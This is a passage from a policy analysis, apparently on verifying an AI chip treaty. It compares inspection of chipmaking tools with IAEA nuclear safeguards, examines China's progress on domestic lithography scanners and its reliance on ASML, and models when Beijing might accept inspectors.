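No country has to accept the protocol, and it spread slowly. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with one in force at the end of June 2025, 28 years after the board's decision. At the end of 2024, another 31 had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, and the agency concluded only that their declared material had remained in peaceful use. The agency will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only where it has the protocol's extra access, and the initial evaluation can take several years.

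In 2012, several governments questioned the IAEA's practice of planning inspections around its assessment of a whole country. Some feared this would lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. After two years of discussion, the agency's members required it to consult the countries concerned and keep strictly to existing agreements.

### How well chip tools fit the nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have much better physical evidence than inspectors of chip fabs would. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and handling them can leave tiny traces that a laboratory can identify in a sample from the building. A scanner leaves no comparable trace of what it has printed. A fab needs a lot of power, very pure water and specialised gases, but a lawful fab needs them too. The electricity supply at Tarmiya was suspicious because a transformer factory had no use for it, whereas a declared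 fab's power use might barely change if it secretly switched from camera chips to AI chips.

The number of items is more encouraging. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The world has far fewer advanced fabs, and few enough scanners to count, though a registry that also covered etching, deposition and measuring machines would be much larger. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests adapting the IAEA's itemised material lists into hardware inventories for data centres. She rates the feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand these inventories, and a tool registry would face the same obstacle.

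The nuclear industry also had commercial secrets to protect, and governments found ways to manage this. They limited routine inspections to strategic points, and the Additional Protocol has an article on protecting confidential information. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspectors at a fab could count scanners and check serial numbers without learning the settings that make a process work. They would have more trouble confirming what each scanner was printing. That access would best reveal a change of use, but companies would resist it most because it could require information they hide even from their customers.

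AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Fast change is less of a problem for chip tools. Immersion scanners have been on the market since the 2000s, so an inspector's list of important machines could stay useful for years. The list would still need regular review, because a country without EUV might find a use for tools that the treaty's drafters had dismissed. Iraq succeeded for a time with a method that the Americans had abandoned decades earlier.

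Institutions may have more trouble keeping up. The IAEA approved its first safeguards system, for small research reactors, in 1961, and the Additional Protocol followed 36 years later. Negotiating the INFCIRC/153 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, and bringing it into force took six of those years. China went from having no immersion scanners of its own to delivering the first few in much less time than the IAEA needed to learn from Iraq. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends building an incomplete system for AI early so that governments can quickly strengthen it. The nuclear record supports this advice, but it also suggests that governments may leave a known gap open for decades until somebody exploits it.

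### The exemption for great powers

The nuclear precedent helps least with the countries that matter most for AI. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states, so the NPT doesn't require either to accept comprehensive inspection. Like the other three nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, they have made "voluntary offers", under which they choose the facilities that the IAEA may inspect. A government can later withdraw a facility or its material, and the IAEA confirmed in its 1989 study that the government may then use them for military purposes. When the agency has been short of money, it has usually cut these inspections first.

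The later reforms kept the exemption. The suppliers' 1992 condition applied only to sales to countries without nuclear weapons. Weapon states have signed Additional Protocols, but they can narrow the terms. In the version the UK government (2024) published, Britain describes its manufacturing of items such as centrifuges only where this is linked to nuclear fuel work in a country without nuclear weapons. A chip treaty with equivalent terms would not require China to report scanners it made for its own fabs.

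No great power has accepted comprehensive IAEA inspection of a nuclear industry that it built itself, but several smaller powers have. Germany and Japan accepted it for their advanced nuclear industries. Argentina and Brazil, which had both developed their own enrichment technology, agreed to inspect each other and to admit IAEA inspectors. These cases show that a country can open a home-grown industry to foreign inspectors without losing it.

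Great powers have accepted more limited inspections:

- **European inspection:** France opened its civil nuclear plants to Euratom's inspectors, as did Britain while it was a member. These inspectors came from a community of allies, and military sites were outside their remit.
- **Missile factories:** Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant for 13 years and watched what left its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The terms were equal, but each side's permanent monitors covered one factory.
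- **Conditions on supplies:** Some regional treaties require safeguards on nuclear exports even when the buyer is a weapon state, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). These conditions cover what a weapon state imports, so they leave its home-built industry alone.
- **Chemical plants:** The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the United States and China on the same terms as everyone else, and its inspectors visit civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. It comes closest to the kind of inspection that a chip treaty would need, although many chemical plants fall outside its routine visits.

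Fischer thought in 1997 that full safeguards in the weapon states were unlikely, and he saw little enthusiasm for inspecting about 110 American power reactors. Apart from the political obstacles, inspectors would have gained little by checking that a reactor in Illinois wasn't supplying a weapons programme, because the United States was allowed to have one. By contrast, a treaty that limited AI chips in both the United States and China would give each country a reason to want inspectors in the other's fabs. The lack of a nuclear precedent is therefore weaker evidence against such inspections than it first appears.

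## How dependent is China still on foreign chipmaking tools?

China still relies on foreign companies for nearly all its advanced lithography, but much less for the other main steps in chipmaking. Its three best-known toolmakers are Naura (mainly deposition machines and furnaces), AMEC (etching machines) and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE (lithography scanners). Domestic companies supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

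| Tool type | Domestic share in 2025 | Main Chinese makers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC | In use, including on advanced lines |
| Deposition | Over 40% | Naura | In use, including on advanced lines |
| Measuring | 25% | Several smaller firms | In use, but most purchases are foreign |
| Lithography, all types | 18% | SMEE | Mostly for older chips and packaging |
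| Immersion DUV | No separate figure | Shanghai Aishengna, a state company | In customer testing |
| EUV | None | A programme coordinated by Huawei | Prototype only |

Foreign suppliers' records would therefore miss many of China's newest etching and deposition machines, while covering nearly all its immersion scanners.

### Naura, AMEC and the tools China can replace

The Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC are growing quickly, but neither can supply the lithography scanner that an advanced fab needs. Naura has only just started developing lithography tools. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis in American Affairs, describes AMEC as the Chinese leader in advanced etching and Naura as dominant in deposition and heat treatment. Naura was the world's fifth-largest chip toolmaker by sales in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and ahead of KLA. It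 took in 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first three quarters of that year, compared with 6 billion yuan in all of 2020, and has orders stretching into 2027. AMEC's revenue and profit both grew by more than 30 percent in 2025.

A newer rival, SiCarrier, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025. *Innovation under Pressure* casts doubt on SiCarrier's claims about its sales and customers, which nobody outside the company has verified.

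The 35 percent figure covers one year's purchases. Fabs keep their machines for many years, so foreign tools must make up a larger share of installed equipment than of that year's purchases. But the domestic share will probably keep rising, because since the end of 2025 the government has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to do this even without state support.

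Two Chinese memory makers are still operating after losing their American suppliers. YMTC lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022, and CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025. CXMT has become an important testing ground for domestic machines. But these cases don't show that a Chinese fab could operate without ASML.

China's chipmaking tool industry is growing, but in March 2026 some of the country's leading chip executives called it "small, fragmented, and weak". They included a co-founder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the heads of Naura, YMTC and a chip-design software company. They wanted the government to consolidate the industry.

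### SMEE's scanners

SMEE has sold scanners for years, but mostly for making older chips. Its largest market share is in i-line machines, which use longer-wavelength light than DUV, and CSIS put that share at only 4 percent worldwide. Its most advanced scanner in regular production is a dry DUV machine for chips of the 90-nanometre generation. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth 110 million yuan (about $16 million) for a less precise scanner, with a resolution of 110 nanometres.

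SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that no fab had ever deployed it. Earlier in 2026, SMEE said at a trade fair that its 28-nanometre immersion system was in the last stage of customer validation, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a fab can test a machine for a long time without using it to make chips for sale.

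In November 2026 SMEE showed a new generation of scanners. It claimed that Chinese companies supplied more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end machines and that these machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). "Front-end" covers any scanner that prints circuits on a wafer, including older dry models, so the claim doesn't establish that SMEE is producing immersion scanners in volume.

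### Aishengna's immersion scanner

The domestic immersion scanners that entered production in July 2026 come from Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known company with no website. Reuters first named it, citing one anonymous source, in a report carried by The Straits Times. Corporate records show that Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital.

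Aishengna took in engineering teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up that had built an earlier immersion prototype and shares an address with Aishengna. SiCarrier owns half of Yuliangsheng, and reporters often describe both firms as part of Huawei's network, although Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Stanciuc quotes a Bernstein analyst who describes Huawei as the project manager of China's DUV effort.

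The reported production figures are hard to reconcile. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in July that the manufacturer planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Three days later, DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna had already delivered five. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but TrendForce points out that the newspaper attributed this target to Yuliangsheng. The 12 may or may not include Aishengna's five. Even 12 would be less than a tenth of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML deploys in a typical year.

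SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025 and hoped to start integrating it into a production line in 2027. Huawei is also running tests on its own lines. The first Aishengna machines were due to go to SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, for validation. The manufacturer ultimately wants to enable production of advanced AI chips, but as of September 2026 the fabs were testing the Yuliangsheng scanner on simpler chips while engineers refined it. Some of the prototypes still use foreign lenses and light sources.

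Almost all of this comes from anonymous sources. In 2024 China's semiconductor association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. As a result, outsiders who follow the subject closely can't be sure whether China will have built five immersion scanners or twelve by the end of the year.

### From a delivered scanner to a working fab

For volume production, a scanner must not only print a sharp pattern but also align each layer with the ones below it, on thousands of wafers, without drifting or breaking down. ASML's leading immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour with an alignment error, called overlay, of 2.5 nanometres. Aishengna has published neither figure. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to an ASML model released in 2008.

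Small errors matter more when a fab uses immersion scanners for advanced chips, because it has to expose some layers several times. Suppose a chip needs 30 critical exposures and each succeeds 99 percent of the time. About 74 percent of chips would survive all 30, but only about 40 percent would if the success rate per exposure fell to 97 percent. A scanner that is good enough for 28-nanometre chips could therefore be a poor choice for 7-nanometre ones, even if it can in principle print both.

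After the July reports, analysts at JP Morgan similarly wrote that a "handful of immersion DUV tools" is not the same as tools fit for high-volume manufacturing. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, who thought it would be very difficult to keep such complex machines running around the clock for a year at commercial standards.

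These are good reasons to think ASML's business is safe for now. They are less reassuring for a treaty, because a government making chips in secret wouldn't need to match ASML's costs. If it needed only a few thousand processors, it could accept low yields, slow machines and frequent repairs. But an unreliable scanner would also need more engineers and spare parts, making a secret fab harder to run and somewhat easier to notice. A scanner that reliably made 28-nanometre chips but failed at multiple patterning would be little use for AI. The tests haven't yet shown publicly whether Aishengna's machine is merely unreliable or fails at multiple patterning.

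### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is much further from production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't exposed a wafer or made a working chip. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 3,000 researchers work across the programme. Huawei coordinates the work, and SMEE is responsible for assembling the system. Former ASML engineers helped reverse-engineer the technology.

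The government wanted the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, treats 2030 as the earliest date for commercial use and warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before.

EUV lithography poses problems beyond generating the light. The scanners guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses, and contamination can quickly spoil the mirrors. Chipmakers also need special resists and nearly flawless masks. *Innovation under Pressure* points out that the Reuters report didn't mention the electron-beam machines that write those masks. The leading suppliers are IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and Japan's NuFlare. There is no public evidence that any Chinese company has a comparable machine proven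 in production. A country that built a working EUV scanner could still depend on foreign machines to write its masks.

News since then has mostly confirmed that China still has far to go. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90 percent domestic. It produced about 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Langdao Silex source is three to five years from mass production, that power and long-term stability are the main obstacles, and that even then it would be only one component of a scanner.

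Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

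*Innovation under Pressure* is more open to the possibility that China will have a working EUV machine before 2030. It suggests this could happen if the secret parts of the programme are further along than Reuters learned, or if AI design tools and experienced engineers speed up the work. Its most optimistic scenario relies on unverified claims that SiCarrier has had a prototype for a year and is building a production process around it. These claims are weak evidence for a forecast, but they are a reason for a treaty to cover EUV development as well as finished scanners.

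### The foreign scanners already in China

China still makes its advanced chips on ASML machines. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous engineer with 30 years' experience in lithography, estimates that 350 advanced immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are operating in the country. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that SMIC has enough ASML machines for the critical layers of its 7-nanometre chips and doesn't currently need domestic scanners for them.

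If the estimate is right and China finishes 12 domestic scanners in 2026, ASML's records would cover 350 of 362 machines, or about 97 percent. Another 20 domestic scanners in 2027 would reduce coverage to about 92 percent if no more foreign ones arrived. At 20 a year, domestic production would take more than 17 years to match the present foreign fleet in number, and longer to match it in capacity if the Chinese machines are slower. But China would probably expand production if its scanners worked well.

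ASML may not know where all its machines are now. TrendForce reports that Chinese chipmakers bought some of their DUV scanners second-hand from other countries. Huawei's fabs in southern China use ASML scanners shipped in 2023 and 2024, and *Innovation under Pressure* says the company probably acquired some of them through intermediaries.

CNAS cites a manufacturing expert who says ASML has to maintain its scanners about every six months, and estimates that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this service. With it, a scanner might last 30 years. But Chinese fabs have been preparing for a cutoff by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Congress is considering a servicing ban that would test these preparations. Under a ban, the fabs would probably keep at least some scanners running by taking parts from others.

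Chinese customers' share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. China had hardly any immersion scanners of its own, so the drop doesn't mean it had replaced ASML's. CNAS says that 70 percent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to China, so Chinese fabs had recently bought many machines that they could use for decades.

### Forecasts of tool independence

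Forecasts for domestic immersion scanners range from about 2030 to the late 2030s. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The first shipments a month later don't refute that forecast, because a few machines undergoing tests are not commercial-scale production, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents them as an embarrassment for it. After the July announcement, James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, still predicted that China would complete a viable scanner capable of 7-nanometre work by 2038. He also noted that Chinese companies held less than 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use.

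The engineer @lithos_graphein thinks that forecasts of about 2030 are far too early. Nikon makes immersion scanners that the engineer considers as good as ASML's, yet it still can't get them into advanced fabs. ASML also uses operating data from the machines it services, including data the fabs can't see, to improve its next model. A newcomer gets no such data until its machines are in production, and it struggles to get them there until they are good. @lithos_graphein therefore argues that continuing to sell China some immersion scanners would keep domestic competitors out of its fabs. If ASML has to abandon its machines in China, the engineer expects those competitors to have an easier way in, because Aishengna could then service the machines, take them apart and access their data.

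The Nikon comparison is strong evidence that a good scanner can still fail to attract buyers, but Nikon's potential customers were free to buy from ASML. Aishengna's customers face export controls, a domestic purchasing rule and pressure from Huawei to try Chinese machines, so they have reasons to accept a scanner that TSMC would reject. ASML's advantage in operating data is harder for Beijing to overcome by decree, although every machine that SMIC tests will give Chinese engineers some data of their own.

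Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna scanner with published yield and throughput, and for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027. The production results would be better evidence that China can replace ASML, but the deliveries would matter sooner to inspectors, who would have to find about 20 more scanners however well the machines worked.

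## Must inspection be agreed before the allied tool monopolies end?

If China builds about 20 immersion scanners in 2027, no foreign supplier will have a record of where they went. Some writers on AI treaties think governments should act before gaps of this kind grow. Applied to chipmaking tools, the case for hurrying goes like this:

1. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States can offer China tools that it can't yet make, and their companies' records show where most of its advanced scanners went.
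2. Each working scanner that China builds makes the offer less valuable and the records less complete.
3. Inspectors can't work inside China unless Beijing agrees, and Beijing is more likely to agree while it wants something in return.
4. Governments should therefore agree on inspection before China can do without foreign tools.

The most explicit published version of this argument concerns chips rather than tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, says these methods have "a window of opportunity", which lasts only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking. The warning applies mainly to devices that manufacturers would have to build into their chips, such as meters that count a chip's operations. These could take years to develop, and governments can insist on them only while they have influence over the manufacturers.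 The review rates physical inspection as possible today, so any deadline for inspecting toolmakers would come from the need for Beijing's consent rather than from engineering.

Scher and colleagues come close to the same argument in their draft treaty of November 2025. They warn that delay makes "the loosening of supply chain bottlenecks" and the spread of AI hardware more likely. But they mention the bottlenecks only in passing, and in their conclusion they link the narrowing window to the rapid advance of AI.

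Other proposals only imply a deadline. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would jointly slow AI development. The project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists chip tracking and an international chip registry among the ways to verify this. The plan assumes ten years before anyone could feasibly assemble computing power that inspectors can't track, according to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme for tracking new chips, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), also depends on the concentrated supply chain, though they expect the concentration to last for years.

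### What an early count would preserve

The argument for hurrying is that the allies will lose both leverage and evidence as China builds its own chipmaking tools, and they will lose the evidence first. SMIC will want ASML's machines for as long as the Chinese ones are slow and unreliable, but ASML's records don't cover Chinese scanners, even bad ones.

The loss of evidence is also harder to reverse. Governments might find something new to offer China in 2032, but they can't go back and watch the scanners leaving a Shanghai factory in 2027.

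China may end 2026 with five domestic immersion scanners or 12, a difference of only about 2 percent when set against its some 350 foreign ones. That uncertainty could grow if nobody counts until the end of 2030. If China builds 12 scanners in 2026 and 20 a year after that, it will have 92 domestic scanners by then. If output instead doubles every year after 2027, it will have 312. ASML's records would be the same in both cases, so inspectors arriving in 2030 would have to work out whether either figure was right or the true number lay in between. They could read the factory's logs and question its engineers, but the government under inspection would have influence over both.

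Inspectors who started at the end of 2026 would have a much easier job. They would first check a baseline inventory against vendors' records covering about 97 percent of the machines, and then count each new scanner as it left the factory. The baseline would stay useful long after foreign suppliers had lost their market share, because every later figure would build on it.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But chip counting started late, and the records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house 15 percent. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but that around a million chips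 would remain unaccounted for. Inspectors do not yet face such a backlog with immersion scanners.

Chinese companies supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, so foreign suppliers' records can no longer provide a nearly complete baseline for those machines. ASML's records have gaps too, since some scanners reached China second-hand or through intermediaries. An inventory would work better if it covered ASML's customers everywhere, because a scanner missing from a fab in another country may have gone to China.

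Counting early also helps because governments have had less reason to hide anything. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but may appear as leaders grasp what is at stake. The same could happen with scanners. A long public negotiation might even encourage hiding, because a government would know to move some machines out of sight before the count.

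Mistakes in the count could also become more serious over time, so a hidden scanner that makes little difference in 2026 could make a large one in 2030. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 120 after four years. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find an undisguised data centre with 10,000 H100s, but 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They consider secret fabs infeasible today but expect them to become feasible as the number of chips needed falls, so they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment.

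The Dutch, Japanese and American governments could save part of this evidence without China's help. They could order their toolmakers to preserve every sales and service record, and could reconcile the serial numbers among themselves. They would need China's agreement only to submit a declaration that they could compare with those records, and to allow visits to check it.

### When would China accept inspection?

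Leverage is easier to think about with a simple model. Suppose China accepts inspection if

V(1 − s) + R ≥ c

Here V is the value to China of relief from export controls if it could make none of the tools itself, and s is the share of the tools it can make, from 0 to 1. The relief is worth less as s rises, because China already has more of what the allies are offering. R is what China gains from inspecting other countries, mainly assurance that the United States isn't secretly making chips or training forbidden models. c is the harm to China from being inspected, which includes lost commercial secrets, exposed military projects and injured pride.

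Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Let V be 100 and c be 40. If China gains nothing from inspecting others (R = 0), the deal lasts until s reaches 0.6, when the relief is worth exactly 40. If R is 20, the deal lasts until s reaches 0.8. If R is 40 or more, the deal never lapses, because China would accept inspection even if it could make every tool itself.

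The limit is sensitive to V. If V were 50 and R were zero, China would refuse once s passed 0.2. The domestic share of tool purchases was already 35 percent in 2025, but purchases may be a poor guide to s because a fab needs every kind of tool. Even the best etching machine is little use for advanced chips without a scanner. The effective value of s could stay low for years and then jump when a domestic immersion scanner became reliable, so allied governments might believe they had plenty of leverage until shortly before they lost it.

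R doesn't depend on who makes China's tools, so it doesn't expire in the same way. But it is hard to raise R without also raising c. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each additional measure of assurance in an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information. If Chinese inspectors get better access to Intel's fabs, R goes up, but American inspectors will expect the same access at SMIC, which raises c. More intrusive inspection helps only if China values what it learns more than what it gives away.

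While China depends on ASML, American officials can learn a lot from sales records and may see little need to let Chinese inspectors into chip plants in Arizona in exchange for more information. Once China makes most of its own scanners, American officials will need inspection much more but have less to offer for it.

### Would an early agreement last?

The inequality still applies to China after it signs early. China can repeat the calculation every year, and if the answer changes, it has a reason to leave. The table shows China's net benefit each year if s is 0.3 when China signs and rises by 0.1 a year, with V and c still at 100 and 40.

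| Year | s | R = 0 | R = 20 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −30 | −10 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | | −40 | 120 | 280 |

With R at zero, China gains for three years, breaks even in the fourth and then loses. If it can leave freely, it will sign, take the relief and expel the inspectors in year five. If the treaty bound it for all eight years, it would lose 40 overall and might not sign, though a government that cared mostly about the next few years might sign anyway. With R at 20, China gains 120 over the eight years, so it would sign even a binding treaty, although it would still be tempted to leave in year seven.

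An early agreement therefore lasts only if it changes the incentives to stay in. It could raise R if Chinese inspectors found their access to American fabs more useful than Beijing had expected. It could lower c if a few years of visits showed that inspectors can count scanners without learning a fab's process settings. The treaty could also penalize withdrawal, for instance by ending all relief on the day the inspectors have to leave. But heavy penalties would make a government less willing to join if it expects to want to withdraw later.

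The form of the relief affects how much a country would lose by withdrawing. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on MIRI's treaty, warns that a country could join, build up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraw. It recommends stricter limits on transfers of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years while a fab can produce chips for many. If China received chips, it would soon need more, and other countries could refuse to supply them, whereas it might keep lithography scanners for decades after withdrawing.

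### Bargaining when power is shifting

Fearon (1995) studied a more violent version of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asked why states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't commit itself to keeping today's bargain. Even if it sincerely wants to avoid war and offers generous terms, it will have an incentive to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage, even when neither side misunderstands the other.

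Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its army was growing, and Germany and Austria feared what it would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that making it was pointless.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits with a total value of B. Side 1 is getting stronger. M₁ and M₂ are what each side can secure for itself without an agreement, and δ is how much both care about the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

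δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much stronger side 1 is about to become. The right side is the surplus, the two sides' joint gain from agreeing. An agreement can survive a shift in power smaller than the surplus. In Powell's simplest case, a war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, and both states care a great deal about the future. Bargaining then fails if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

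China is the rising side in chip tools. It could promise to keep admitting inspectors after it no longer needs ASML, but the allies would have trouble believing it. They might then keep the controls, even though both sides would have preferred to trade relief for inspection. This is a serious problem for the closing-window argument, because China's growing independence makes an agreement both urgent and hard to trust.

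The comparison with war has limits, because the immediate result of failed inspection talks would probably be more export controls and more secrecy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does apply Fearon's reasoning to fighting, and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence. Even if war over lithography is unlikely, a promise of future access is worth less if the country making it will soon have no reason to keep it.

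Powell's condition also implies that slow shifts are easier to manage than fast ones. He discusses a model of Fearon's in which each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and the states keep adjusting their terms and never fight. Twenty new scanners a year is a fairly slow shift next to a fleet of 350, and a treaty with regular reviews might keep up with it. A sudden breakthrough in domestic lithography would be more dangerous. The size of the surplus also matters. If leaders in both countries came to see uncontrolled AI development as a grave threat to themselves, they would lose so much without a treaty that it could survive a large change in who makes the tools. If they see AI development mainly as a commercial contest, a small change could end the treaty.

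One remedy Fearon suggests is for the rising state to limit the sources of its new strength. China could accept a ceiling on how many scanners it builds, much as Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's council cap chip production. That would reassure the allies more than a promise about inspectors, but Beijing would have to restrain an industry it has spent years trying to build.

### Is there really a deadline?

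Several people who know the industry or the treaty proposals see no need to rush. The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein writes that "Time is Washington's friend", because the chips China makes with its present tools will gradually become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated through the coming years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a view that self-sufficient Chinese chipmaking is "years if not decades away". If competitive Chinese immersion scanners arrive in the late 2030s, as some forecasts predict, the allies could have ten more years of leverage.

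These are forecasts of when China will be able to compete, so they are relevant to leverage but hardly at all to evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten measure supplier concentration by looking at TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML's monopoly on EUV. These could all stay the same while unrecorded immersion scanners accumulated in China.

Negotiations could also take up much of the ten years. Euratom's nuclear safeguards agreement took six years, even though the governments involved were mostly friendly. If talks on chip tools began in 2027 and took as long, inspectors would start in 2033, after the earliest forecast dates for Chinese independence and only a couple of years before the middle ones.

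IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the American lead in AI to gain time and leverage, partly through stronger controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment. It would use the time to develop verification technology and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. If the controls work as intended, V(1 − s) will stay high for longer, but the controls would not create a record of the scanners that China builds in the meantime.

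### Beijing may prefer to wait

China might reasonably decide that its position will improve. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept that its AI models will lag in the meantime. It would hope to keep the gap to a year or two by using smuggled chips and stolen technology. A government with this plan has little reason to accept inspectors early in those ten years.

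In the simple model, however, China gains nothing by waiting if it can leave whenever it likes, because it could take the relief now and quit once it no longer needs the relief. Signing needn't slow its toolmakers either. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing already buys advanced American chips where it can while strengthening its own industry.

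But the model leaves out some good reasons to wait. American officials could use an inventory of China's fabs to decide which companies to sanction next, and China can't be sure that they wouldn't. Inspectors would probably also find smuggled chips. Both risks are greatest while China depends on foreign technology, so c may fall as s rises. A self-sufficient China would have less to fear from sanctions and perhaps less to hide. R could also rise if AI became more frightening. Scher and colleagues expect political will to grow as leaders come to understand the risks. If R grows faster than relief loses its value, Beijing could be more willing to accept inspection in 2035 than in 2027.

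That possibility weakens the claim that governments must reach a full agreement now or lose the chance. It does less damage to the claim about evidence, because even a China that wanted inspection in 2035 would have trouble proving how many scanners it had built since 2026.

The United States and China may not be able to reach a full agreement at present anyway. They have an AI dialogue, and McGuire, the former official who argues for tighter export controls, thinks its goals should include limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It also cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks the talks could instead set up a mechanism for managing crises. If crisis management is the most the two governments will discuss,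 neither is likely to open its toolmakers to the other's inspectors soon. They might still agree to something smaller, such as telling each other how many immersion scanners they have and where. Scher and colleagues would likewise build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Terms accepted under pressure

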